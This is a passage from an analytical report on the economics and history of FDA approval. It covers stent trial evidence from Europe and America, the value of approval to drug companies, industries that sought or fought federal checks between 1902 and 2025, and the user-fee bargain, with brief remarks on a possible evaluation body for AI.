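In *Approval Regulation*, a set of slides about the theory, Carpenter predicts that the growth in demand should outweigh the loss of products that never reach the market. He proposes testing this by checking whether people consume more after a government introduces approval regulation. He cites research by the economist Marc Law, who found that Americans ate more of the foods that state laws regulated in the early twentieth century, though those laws did not require approval before sale. For medicines, Carpenter had some encouraging evidence from insurers' decisions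 about which drugs to cover, but thought it was "too early to say".

### Coronary stents in Europe and America

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) provides stronger evidence from coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors place in narrowed heart arteries. The FDA usually wanted large randomised trials showing that a stent was effective. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certified stents, and a maker could usually satisfy them with smaller, cheaper trials.

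The study used monthly prices and quantities from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Among stents with published trials, the median number of patients tested before launch was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. Only a fifth of the European stents had a published trial. But European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in America, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

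This delay made a natural experiment possible. Some stents already on sale in Europe were going through American trials, and others were not. European cardiologists could follow the trial results at conferences and in journals. The stents in trials were more popular from the start, but cardiologists seemed about equally uncertain about both groups, judging by how widely use varied among products.

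Over the next two years, use of the stents in American trials grew about 2.7-fold and use of the others about 1.6-fold, relative to the number of patients who had the diagnostic procedure but received no stent. The variation in use fell by more than half among the stents in trials and by about 15% among the rest. We would expect both differences if doctors were learning from the trials, but neither is estimated precisely. The gap in growth was 0.56 on the study's logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.34, so it could be due to chance.

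Other comparisons strengthen the case. The same kind of growth did not appear when stents went on sale in America, where doctors already had the trial results. Grennan and Town also found no signs of learning for balloon catheters, which are simpler devices that faced similar rules in America and Europe. Demand fell when trial results were bad. Johnson and Johnson acquired a stent called CoStar after promising early results, but it proved less effective than existing stents in the large American trial, and its share of the European market collapsed.

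Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how many patients would receive a stent under different rules. With no testing, 12.5% of those who had the diagnostic procedure would get one. European testing would raise this to 24.0%, and another twelve months of trials would raise it to 27.9%. These estimates assume that prices and the range of products stay the same. The 12.5% is also a long extrapolation, because every stent in the data had passed at least the European checks.

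Longer trials also delay good products and discourage some makers from entering the market. Allowing for both effects, Grennan and Town calculated that the best policy would add 16 or 17 months of trials to the European requirement, which is close to what the FDA demanded. European patients would gain 5% to 7% in welfare, though less than half as much after accounting for what European doctors already learned from American trials. The EU has since tightened its rules. On an LSE blog, the two economists called this a step in the right direction for stents, but warned against applying their numbers to other products.

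The study supports testing more clearly than it supports approval. European demand did not jump when the FDA approved a stent, which suggests doctors responded to the data as it came out. The model implies that makers would need no trials beyond the European minimum before sale if hospitals tracked patients well enough to learn as much from ordinary use as from trials. But Grennan and Town found practically no learning from ordinary use. They also treat doctors as risk-averse and makers as no surer of quality than doctors are, so their results don't test the claim about risk-neutral buyers or Akerlof's lemons problem.

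### Could private certifiers do the same?

If buyers mainly need trustworthy information, the government may not have to require it. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to cope with uncertain quality. *The Sensible Alternative*, an essay on a libertarian website, argues that these and other voluntary practices, together with lawsuits, could replace the FDA's veto. Its main example is Underwriters' Laboratories, a private organisation that tests electrical goods. Manufacturers may sell without its mark, but shops prefer products that have it. Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers could screen medicines in the same way, and the American Medical Association's old seal is a precedent. The essay blames the FDA for the weakness of private drug certifiers today, since companies that must go through FDA review have little reason to buy another evaluation.

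The Cato Institute has proposed competing private certifiers for medical devices, and the Hoover Institution has pointed to Europe's notified bodies as proof that such a system works. Economic theory gives this idea some support. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. If companies can prove their quality cheaply, the best one does so. Buyers then think less of the others, so the next best has a reason to prove its quality too, and eventually only the worst stay silent. The model by Carpenter and colleagues leaves out this pressure, because the company in it gains nothing from impressing buyers.

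But proving that a medical product works is expensive. Stent trials cost about $1.6 million a month, and a company can pay for one and then lose its market, as happened with CoStar. Grennan and Town find that testing often costs makers more than they gain from it, even when patients benefit. Makers that stayed out of the American market could have run large trials to persuade European doctors, but most launched without publishing any trial. This counts against the libertarian argument, though some of these products may have had too few patients for a large trial to pay for itself.

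Europe also required a certificate, but a maker could choose among more than 70 notified bodies to issue it, which gave each body a reason not to be the strictest. These bodies seem to have kept clearly unsafe stents off the market, but patients would probably have benefited if they had asked for more evidence of effectiveness.

*The Sensible Alternative* presents Moody's as one of its models. Moody's rates the safety of bonds and is paid by the companies that issue them. Before the 2008 crisis, it gave its highest rating to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Underwriters' Laboratories is also paid by the firms it judges but has kept its good reputation, perhaps because a faulty appliance is easier to trace than one bad loan among thousands. A bad medicine can also be hard to trace. When a patient on a useless heart drug dies, the family and the doctor will usually blame the disease.

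## What FDA approval is worth to a company

A company needs FDA approval because selling a drug without it is illegal. Approval may also make buyers more confident, as the economists' model predicts. It holds off competitors, makes insurers more willing to pay, protects some products from lawsuits and helps with regulators abroad. A company gets most of these benefits at about the same time, so its sales alone can't show how much of approval's value comes from the law and how much from the FDA's reputation.

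### Benefits that come with permission

Permission to sell is worth more because rivals need it too. For five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, other companies generally can't apply to sell a copy on the strength of the original trials. A company that runs new trials of an older drug can get three years of similar protection. A drug for a rare disease can get seven years, according to Kathleen Miller, who worked in the agency's planning office when she wrote *Do investors value the FDA orphan drug designation?* (2017). These protections are separate from patents, so a company can have one without the other.

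The FDA may also unintentionally favour early entrants and large companies. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) mathematically models an agency that no company has captured. In the model, the agency still tends to approve the first drug for a disease faster than later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better. It also moves faster for companies that apply often, because it knows them better. A delay that could cripple a start-up would do relatively little harm to a large company. The same approval can therefore be worth more to one company than to another.

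Most patients don't pay the full price of their medicines, so a company also needs insurers to cover its drug. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, generally restricts its prescription drug benefit to approved drugs. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has to cover nearly every approved drug whose maker agrees to pay rebates. Private insurers have more freedom to choose which drugs they cover. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes insurers and doctors as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to cover or recommend a drug the FDA has approved.

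Protection from lawsuits depends on the product. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design or labelling of devices that, like this catheter, had gone through the FDA's full approval process. The Court relied on a clause in the 1976 device law that stops states from adding their own safety requirements. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

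Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld a multimillion-dollar award against the drugmaker Wyeth to Diana Levine, who lost part of her arm after an injection of its anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warnings, but Wyeth could have strengthened them without waiting for the agency's permission. Approval therefore gives makers of high-risk devices a legal protection that makers of brand-name drugs mostly lack.

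FDA approval also helps companies get their drugs approved abroad. Since 2024, for example, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a shorter review to drugs already approved by the FDA or one of several other agencies it trusts. No American law requires this, so the benefit comes from the FDA's reputation.

### Colchicine

The history of colchicine, a gout drug, shows how much exclusivity can be worth on its own. Doctors had treated gout with the plant that contains colchicine since antiquity, and American companies had sold colchicine tablets without FDA approval since the nineteenth century. In the 2000s the FDA began pressing makers of such old drugs to apply for approval. URL Pharma ran a week-long trial in gout patients and studied how colchicine interacts with other medicines. In 2009 the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, and gave it three years of exclusivity for gout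 attacks and seven for a rare inherited fever.

The price of colchicine rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, as Kesselheim and Solomon described in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2010. URL Pharma sued its competitors, and later in 2010 the FDA told the remaining makers of unapproved colchicine tablets to stop.

The studies showed that a lower dose worked about as well as the traditional one and caused fewer side effects, and they taught doctors more about dangerous drug combinations. But doctors could have applied these findings to any company's colchicine. Patients had no reason to value a familiar pill fifty times as highly as before, and they paid the new price because the cheap versions were disappearing. URL Pharma would have earned much less from the same trial and the same FDA approval if its competitors could have kept selling.

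### What share prices show

FDA decisions can move a company's share price within hours. In 1987, Genentech lost a quarter of its value when its shares fell by $11.50, to $36.75. *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA* (Bennett, The Scientist) reports that the FDA's advisory panel had declined to recommend approval of TPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots in heart attack patients. That was worse news than the hint of doubt that Reason describes. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), analysts expected the company to lose up to $350 million in sales and a two-year lead over its competitors because of the delay. Shares in three other biotechnology firms, Chiron, Amgen and Cetus, fell by between 7% and 10%, so investors seem to have lowered their expectations for the whole young industry.

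The FDA approved TPA that November. G. Kirk Raab, Genentech's president, called this "the ultimate endorsement of biotechnology" (Los Angeles Times, *Genentech Calls Approval by FDA of Heart Drug Biotech ‘Endorsement’*), and analysts predicted annual sales of $500 million to $1 billion. But early sales missed forecasts, and Genentech's shares fell steadily from the peak they had reached in anticipation of approval (Los Angeles Times, *Investors Rush to Sell Genentech Stock*). They fell again some years later, when a medical journal judged TPA only slightly more effective than streptokinase, a drug that cost about a tenth as much (*Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value*). Hospitals still had to decide whether a drug the FDA had found safe and effective was worth up to $2,500 a dose.

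A single company's case may be unusual, so economists use event studies, which compare how a share price moved after a piece of news with how they would have expected it to move otherwise. These studies find that approvals move share prices surprisingly little. Kathleen Miller cites estimates of between 0.35% and 1.53%. Refusals move them far more. *How does news affect biopharma stock prices?* (Cho, Singh and Lo, 2024) examined half a million news items about 1,012 companies between 2000 and 2022, and found that shares fell by 9.2% on average when the FDA denied approval. The fall was 16.3% for biotechnology companies, which often depend on one product, and 5.8% for pharmaceutical companies.

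The difference arises because investors usually expect the FDA to approve a drug. Suppose a drug will be worth $1 billion to its maker if the FDA approves it and nothing otherwise, and investors think approval is 90% likely. The company's market value already includes $900 million for the drug. Approval adds the remaining $100 million, while refusal takes away $900 million. In practice, a refusal often only delays approval, so a company may lose less than this.

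*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022; working paper, since updated) estimates what an approved drug is worth by dividing the gain in the company's value at approval by the chance that the drug would have failed at that stage. In the paper's American data, the FDA eventually approved 92.9% of the applications with a known outcome. For all but the largest companies, the average estimate is $2.16 billion. It ranges from $1.4 billion for heart and circulation drugs to $7.1 billion for rare-disease drugs.

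These figures depend on Aryal and colleagues' strong assumptions that approval never lowers a company's value and that investors learn nothing else on the day, such as how restrictive the label will be. Because refusals are rare, a small error in the estimated chance of refusal also changes the result a lot. If the chance were 5% instead of 10%, the same jump in share price would imply a drug worth twice as much. The estimates also include everything that makes an approved drug profitable, such as its patents and the number of patients who need it. They show that being allowed to sell a good drug is worth a great deal, but they can't separate the value of permission to sell from the value of the FDA's good opinion.

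Investors' reactions to fast-track status offer a better clue about that opinion. The FDA gives this status to drugs in development that could treat a serious condition and fill an unmet need. The company gets more meetings with the agency and can submit its application in parts, but it gets no explicit financial benefit. Shares still rose by 5.8% on average in the study by Cho and colleagues. The FDA's orphan designation, for drugs that treat rare diseases, brings tax credits, an exemption from fees and the prospect of seven years' exclusivity. Yet Kathleen Miller found that shares rose by only 3.4% on average across 323 announcements of this designation.

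Kathleen Miller offers several explanations for the reaction that don't require investors to value the FDA's attention more than money. Fast-track drugs often have larger markets, and they tend to be further along in development and so less likely to fail. Investors may also expect faster approval, which is a legal benefit. The reaction is also consistent with the agency's early judgement having some value of its own, but nobody has measured how much.

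### The price of four months

Companies also trade the right to a faster decision. The FDA gives a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for certain drugs for tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases or threats such as biological weapons (FDA, 2025). The company can use the voucher on another drug or sell it, and according to the Federal Register, buyers can resell it until somebody uses it. The FDA aims to review a drug with a voucher in six months instead of the usual ten.

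In 2014 Gilead paid $125 million for a priority review voucher, a record at the time. Other vouchers sold for $155 million in June 2025 and $200 million in January 2026, according to a list from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold one for $180 million in April (Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*). In November BioNTech agreed to pay $205 million for a voucher to use on an unnamed cancer drug, according to trend.at's *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV* (2026). *Option auf Zeitgewinn* (2026), a German financial report, estimates that the voucher will bring the FDA's decision forward by about four months, so BioNTech is paying about $51 million for each month.

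An ordinary application costs far less. The FDA's fee page, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product. BioNTech's voucher costs about 45 times as much as an application, and the company will owe the FDA a further fee when it uses the voucher.

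A voucher only gives its buyer a chance to start selling a drug sooner. The standard of proof stays the same, and the FDA's verdict is no more reassuring to patients. Before Knight Therapeutics sold its voucher to Gilead, Knight's head said that a large company might want one to catch up in a race to market or to stop a competitor from getting ahead (RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals). Voucher prices are therefore good evidence of what early legal permission is worth, at least for drugs with high expected sales, but they are almost no evidence of the value of trust.

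The Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers are a different scheme, part of the Trump administration's push for faster reviews, and companies can't sell them. The FDA has reportedly shelved the scheme, though its parent department says the pilot is continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

### A seal that companies could not display

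The 1938 Act barred companies from mentioning a drug's FDA approval in labels or advertisements, and Congress lifted the ban only in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997. That companies couldn't advertise approval for almost sixty years suggests that patients' trust in the FDA was not the main source of its value to them.

In the meantime, approval affected sales through the doctors who decided what to prescribe, the pharmacists who decided what to stock, and the insurers who decided what to pay for. Doctors used a label whose wording the FDA had reviewed. Many of these people probably assumed that any medicine sold openly on prescription had passed the agency's review, although some, such as colchicine, had not.

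Many patients also thought approval meant more than it does. An approved drug can have serious side effects, and its benefits can be small. But in a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults that Schwartz and Woloshin published in 2011, 39% believed that the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approved only drugs without serious side effects. In an earlier survey in Sacramento by Bell, Kravitz and Wilkes (1999), 43% thought companies could advertise only "completely safe" drugs to the public.

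This confidence probably helps companies, since a patient who thinks all approved drugs are highly effective has less reason to question a prescription. But the surveys didn't measure what people bought, and patients need a doctor's agreement to get a prescription drug.

### How much is reputation worth?

Nobody has separated the legal part of approval's value from the reputational part. The nearest thing to a test is to look at cases where only one was present. Doctors already trusted colchicine, and legal exclusivity raised its price more than fiftyfold. In Europe, FDA approval had no legal force, and it brought no jump in demand for the stents that Grennan and Town studied.

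But those cardiologists had already seen the trial results. A family doctor who has to keep track of hundreds of drugs may rely more on the FDA's judgement, and a patient may rely on it even more. Even so, most of what approval is worth to a company seems to come from the legal permission to sell. BioNTech is paying $205 million to get a decision on that permission sooner, and the average approved drug in Aryal and colleagues' study would earn nothing in America without it.

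Reputation matters more than this comparison suggests, because it supports some of the legal benefits. Insurers and foreign regulators rely on FDA approval in their rules because they think the agency does its work well, and Congress might not have kept the veto for an agency it considered incompetent. If the FDA lost its reputation, companies would still need its approval, but that approval would help them less with insurers and foreign regulators.

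An AI evaluation body with no legal power would at first have to rely on its reputation alone. The AI Now Institute found in 2024 that AI companies needed no approval comparable to the FDA's to enter the market. A good report from the evaluation body could still be worth paying for if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies that lacked one.

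## Which industries sought federal approval and which fought it

Some American industries asked the federal government to license or inspect them, or agreed when others proposed it, even though the law could block products they were already free to sell. Other industries fought such laws for years. Eight cases between 1902 and 2025 suggest that companies mostly accept a government check when something else already restricts or threatens their sales.

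### Vaccines and antitoxins, 1902

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum made from the blood of horses injected with diphtheria toxin. That autumn the St. Louis health department distributed serum from a horse that turned out to have tetanus, and thirteen children died. In Camden, New Jersey, about eighty people caught tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and eleven died. H.K. Mulford, a Philadelphia company, supplied almost all of Camden's vaccine. The city's health board blamed infected wounds, but many people suspected the vaccine. In Chicago, parents began to refuse antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November.

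Vaccine and antitoxin makers had to worry about government competition as well as frightened customers. Several city health departments already produced antitoxin, and Massachusetts was moving towards making smallpox vaccine and giving it away. Public debate centred on whether the government should regulate the companies or replace them.

A bill to license the companies reached Congress in April 1902. It passed without hearings or floor debate, and Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July. The surviving records don't show who was behind it, but the circumstances strongly suggest it was the large makers, working quietly with the Public Health Service, which would run the scheme. The Senate's leaders were generally hostile to regulation and blocked the Food and Drugs Act, which some industries opposed, until 1906.

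The Public Health Service inspected factories and tested products in its own laboratory, and makers had to bring their factories up to standard. Inspectors recommended licences for six of the first ten plants and refused the other four, two of which later passed. Several firms closed rather than submit to inspection. Parke-Davis, one of the largest makers, had told the agency that the regulations "cannot be too stringent for us". It may have wanted to win back the public, to get rid of weaker competitors, or both. Patients also benefited, because vaccines became much cleaner and rarely caused painful arms.

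The makers soon also asked the Public Health Service for a standard antitoxin so they could measure the strength of their own against it, and the agency began supplying one in 1905. The agency believed at first that it couldn't refuse a licence to a useless product, so it read the law narrowly and left many products unlicensed to keep government licence numbers off worthless ones.

### Shrimp canners who paid for a label

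Shrimp canners, unlike drug companies at the time, could use the FDA's name to sell their product. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *Shrimp Packing Industry in the South Atlantic and Gulf States* reports that officials had seized and condemned hundreds of spoiled samples of canned shrimp. In June 1934 Congress let packers pay for FDA inspectors to supervise their plants. Packers who passed could use the words "Production Supervised by the U. S. Food and Drug Administration".

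Joining was voluntary. Three canneries in Biloxi, Mississippi, were the first to join, that September. In the first season, 22 plants took part and packed about 27% of the industry's cases. In the second, 39 plants took part and packed 90%. Members had to screen out insects, replace wooden tables and tanks with metal ones, and fit their pressure cookers with instruments that recorded each run.

The packers at first paid the whole cost of inspection. Congress authorized a subsidy in August 1935 but did not provide the money, $40,000 a year, until the 1936–37 season. Most of the industry therefore joined while still paying the full cost, though some packers may have expected a subsidy.

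The inspection mark was valuable enough for at least one packer to misuse. Marko Skrmetta of the Deer Island Fish & Oyster Company pleaded guilty to using it unlawfully, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of canned shrimp in the unlawful use of sea-food inspection legend*. Under the inspection law, which Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) reproduces, faking the mark carried up to a year in prison, a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, or both. The court fined Skrmetta $1,000 but suspended payment and put him on probation.

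This is the clearest case of companies choosing to pay for the FDA's approval, but they were also paying to reduce their risk of FDA seizures and prosecutions. The agency could still seize any canner's bad shrimp, and it promoted supervision as a way to make such action unnecessary. A packer might have joined to reassure shoppers or to stop losing stock, and we can't tell from the membership figures which mattered more.

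### Insulin and penicillin

The University of Toronto controlled the patents on insulin, which had no history of scandal, and licensed only makers that tested every lot and sent a sample to Toronto for a second test. Grant explains in *Certification of Insulin* that one of those patents was due to expire on 23 December 1941, which would end Toronto's control over American production. The danger was serious because too weak a dose can put a person with diabetes into a coma and too strong a dose can send them into shock. The FDA had never built a laboratory that could measure insulin's strength reliably, because Toronto's system had worked so well.

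The American Medical Association and the trustees of the United States Pharmacopeia, a private body that publishes drug standards, looked for a replacement. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, suggested that the Pharmacopeia do the testing. Its trustees refused and proposed that the FDA certify every batch. Congress took four days to pass a law against selling insulin from an uncertified batch, and the president signed it the day before the patent expired.

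Neither the FDA nor the insulin makers led this campaign, but the makers benefited from it. They suggested most of the tests and standards that the FDA then enforced. The fees that funded the programme cost them less than three-tenths of a cent per vial on average. They had also been doing such tests for years under Toronto's rules, while a newcomer would have had to learn how.

Penicillin makers were also used to outside testing. In September 1943, at the request of the armed forces and the War Production Board, the FDA began checking every lot. By 1945 there was enough penicillin for civilians, and that July Congress made certification compulsory. Again, no scandal had damaged buyers' trust, but early penicillin was impure, its strength was hard to measure, and inexperienced firms were about to start making it.

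The drug industry supported the penicillin law on the conditions that the FDA would not extend such testing to drugs in general, would stop once manufacturing had improved, and would work fast. The makers paid for this programme too, at an average of seven-hundredths of a cent per daily dose, according to Welch in *Certification of Antibiotics*. In ten years the FDA examined about 150,000 batches of penicillin and several later antibiotics. The FDA rejected, or the makers withdrew, more than 1,000 batches. These were under 1% of the total, but removing them kept more than 70 million substandard daily doses from patients.

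Welch ran the programme and had reasons to praise it. In 1959 a magazine revealed that he also held well-paid posts at antibiotics journals, which sold advertising and reprints to drug companies. An outside committee found no favouritism in his division's decisions.

By the mid-1950s the number of American penicillin makers had fallen from 20 to 9, and four of them produced about 70% of the supply. Over the same period the price the Army paid for 100,000 units fell from as much as $20 to less than 2 cents. That drop is a likelier reason for firms to leave the market than certification, since the fees were tiny.

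In 1949 Congress added three more antibiotics to the programme. The makers of two of them, Lederle and Commercial Solvents, had asked for this, according to the FDA's commissioner. After that the industry mostly wanted to get out. In 1950 it proposed that the FDA review evidence that each new antibiotic was safe and effective, to replace the tests on every batch. The FDA kept the tests. In 1954 Paul Gerden, a critic of the programme, mocked the agency for having called it temporary. The FDA did not exempt all antibiotics from the tests until 1982.

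Antibiotics that Congress had not named could be sold after an ordinary safety review, without a certificate for each batch. Welch lists one of them, oxytetracycline, among the seven most used antibiotics. Doctors evidently did not insist on batch certificates, so its makers had little commercial reason to ask for them.

### Patent medicines and prescription drugs

The makers of patent medicines fought Franklin Roosevelt's food and drug bill from 1933. Their trade group, the Proprietary Association, represented an industry with annual sales of $300 million, according to *Time*, and its members made well-known products such as Listerine. One maker warned newspapers that it would cancel all its advertising if the bill passed. The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 Quotes*, an advocacy group's collection, also includes a New York trade group's prediction that the bill would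 close dozens of factories and hundreds of stores. According to the same collection, H.B. Thompson of the Proprietary Association told a Senate committee he doubted that the packaged-medicine business could continue.

The threat to advertising seems to have worked. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, found that the New York Times had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought newspapers' fear of losing revenue was a large part of the reason. Cavers had helped draft the bill and admitted that this made him biased.

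His account also shows that, for most of those years, the medicine makers were fighting hard against a law milder than one requiring approval. It would mainly have made false claims and dangerous products easier to punish. The drafters kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they happened. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have protected consumers much better but had no chance of passing. The veto over new drugs came only after Elixir Sulfanilamide.

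Some companies stood to gain from higher standards, but according to Cavers, their fear of new burdens outweighed the benefits they expected. He thought important parts of the trades would probably have backed a considerably weaker bill. In April 1933, officials asked food and drug companies for their views without showing them a draft, which aroused suspicions that never went away.

The opponents were also afraid of killing the bill outright. Their sales depended on goodwill built through years of advertising, and customers might conclude that the industry could not survive inspection. They therefore tried for a law that was weak enough to live with but that the public would believe was adequate.

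Prescription drug makers had more scientific products, but they too were protecting what they already sold when they fought the efficacy requirement that became law in 1962. The FDA did later use the requirement to take many of their products off the market. The companies had also been irritated with the FDA for years. Reason describes their annoyance in the 1950s when the agency demanded a new approval, with clinical trials, for a lower dose of a drug it had already approved.

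### Supplements and laboratory tests

Supplement makers won much more than the patent-medicine makers had. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without FDA approval, and the agency has to prove that a supplement is dangerous. Health-food shops joined the makers in lobbying for the law, as did their customers, many of whom feared that the FDA would take their vitamins away.

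Under the 1994 law, a company may claim that a supplement supports a normal function of the body, such as digestion, if the label says that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. Shrimp canners had paid to put the FDA's name on their products as a recommendation, whereas supplement makers print it in a disclaimer and people still buy the products. Reason describes supplements as, in some ways, the modern patent medicines.

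The latest fight concerned laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. They include most screening tests for newborn babies and some genetic tests for cancer, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had long claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them as medical devices. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*, companies would have needed FDA clearance to keep selling tests already in use.

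The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal court in Texas, struck down the whole rule because Congress had not given the FDA the power to regulate these tests. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, writes that their regulation has been one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades. Laboratories already needed federal certification under a separate law, so FDA clearance would have added less to their credibility than to that of an industry nobody inspected.

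### Comparing the eight cases

The table compares the cases by four features that might explain why a company would want a government check. Entries are marked "probably" because a large firm can spread the cost of tests and equipment over more sales.

| Industry and response | Could buyers judge quality? | Did harm fall on the buyer or user? | Was it already selling freely? | Could large firms comply more cheaply? |
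|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and antitoxins, 1902: sought | No | Yes | Yes, but governments might take over production | Yes |
| Canned shrimp, 1934: sought | Not before opening the can | Yes | Yes, but with frequent seizures | Probably |
| Insulin, 1941: accepted | No | Yes | No, only under Toronto's licence | Existing makers could |
| Penicillin, 1945: accepted | No | Yes | No, the FDA tested every lot | Probably, but fees were tiny |
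| Patent medicines, 1933–38: fought | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Prescription drugs, before 1962: fought | Rarely | Yes | Yes, after a safety review | Yes |
| Supplements, 1994: fought | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Laboratory tests, 2024–25: fought | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The first two features hardly vary, so they can't explain why some industries wanted a check and others didn't. Buyers had trouble judging quality in all eight cases. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter gives the example of a person who takes a useless drug when flu is at its worst, soon feels better, and may credit the drug. Such ignorance may be necessary for a government check to be valuable, but it does not make companies ask for one. Patent-medicine makers had customers who couldn't tell whether a remedy worked, and many made a lot of money as a result.

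The third feature fits better, because industries that were selling freely, as AI developers mostly are today, fought the new rules. Insulin and penicillin makers already had someone testing their products, so certification changed little for them. Shrimp canners were legally free to sell but kept losing stock to seizures. The vaccine makers are a partial exception, because no regulator restricted their sales in 1901, but they feared that customers would stop buying and that governments would take over the business.

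The advantage of large firms is central to capture theory, but firms with that advantage have both supported and opposed regulation. It may help explain why Parke-Davis wanted strict rules in 1902. In 1962, however, the large drug companies opposed the efficacy requirement even though they could afford trials more easily than small ones, probably because their own products might fail.

The table doesn't show what each check tested. The checks that companies accepted mainly tested whether a factory was clean or a batch was up to standard. Good firms could expect to pass, and people already wanted the products. The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug worked, and a company with a popular but useless drug had nothing to gain from finding out. Penicillin is an exception, because makers of new penicillin products also had to show that the products worked in patients. They may have minded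 less because penicillin itself clearly worked.

Eight cases can't prove any of this. They come from different periods, and the judgements in the table rest on accounts written after the outcome was known. The cases also include no industries that wanted federal approval and failed to get it, and adding them could change the pattern.

The four industries differed in how far they "demanded" approval. The canners came closest, since they could have refused and most of them paid. The vaccine makers preferred licences to competition from governments, and the penicillin makers agreed to what they thought was a short extension of wartime testing. For insulin, the main request came from doctors and the Pharmacopeia. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* describes three explanations for the rise of federal regulation, including a public-interest view. Insulin fits that view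 best, because Congress acted before anybody had been hurt and the main request came from outside the industry.

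## When drug companies and doctors defended the FDA, and what it achieved

American drug companies fought the FDA's powers for decades, but since 1992 they have helped pay the staff who exercise them. That gives the companies a stake in an agency that can still refuse their products. They have defended it against members of Congress, a federal judge and the Trump administration, sometimes alongside doctors. They were mostly defending predictable review by experienced staff, and only occasionally a strict standard of proof.

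### The user-fee bargain

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, and 70% of new medicines were approved in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which the American Action Forum's *Primer* describes as an exchange of fees for performance goals, mainly deadlines. Companies had opposed earlier fee proposals as a tax, but they accepted this one because the money would pay for extra drug reviewers and could not replace the funding Congress already gave the agency.

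The Act lasts five years at a time, and Congress has renewed it six times. Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry negotiators agree on new goals, and the companies then lobby Congress to enact the agreement. If the Act lapsed, the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers, so every five years the industry has a strong reason to support the agency.

The chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees alone for what followed. The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one, and about 70% of new medicines win approval first in the United States. The chamber overstates its case a little, because it compares an average with a median. Carpenter, interviewed by WNYC Studios, also credited computers and changes to the rules. But the former FDA employee writing in Asterisk credits the fees with paying for a workforce that more than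 doubled between 2008 and 2019.

The current Act expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress a proposal for the next one by 15 January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In the negotiations, the FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trial overseas. By April 2026 the industry appeared to have used its position to turn this into a $2 million discount for running the trial in the United States, as reported in BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

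The talks ended in May, and the FDA published the draft agreement in August. PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies, and BIO, which represents biotechnology firms, both endorsed it (RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*). *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) describes it as the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before, with less hiring. So the companies backed a smaller deal just after the FDA had lost thousands of employees, perhaps because the agency was already struggling to fill its existing jobs.

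### Plans for private review and for approval on safety alone

The bargain faced its first big test after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. A think tank close to Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, proposed that private bodies review drugs under the FDA's supervision, and bills in 1996 would have moved some reviews outside the agency. Supplement makers had avoided the need for FDA approval in 1994 with a noisy public campaign. Drug companies also wanted many changes at the agency, but the large ones generally put more effort into getting faster reviews than into replacing the reviewers. Their fees were already buying faster decisions, and doctors and insurers would probably have been less impressed by a certificate from an unknown private firm than by FDA approval.

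Patient groups, consumer groups and the Clinton administration opposed private review more openly than the companies did, so the companies deserve only part of the credit for stopping it. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 renewed the fees and let accredited private bodies review some lower-risk medical devices, but it kept drug review at the FDA. It also confirmed that the FDA could accept one good trial with supporting evidence instead of two trials.

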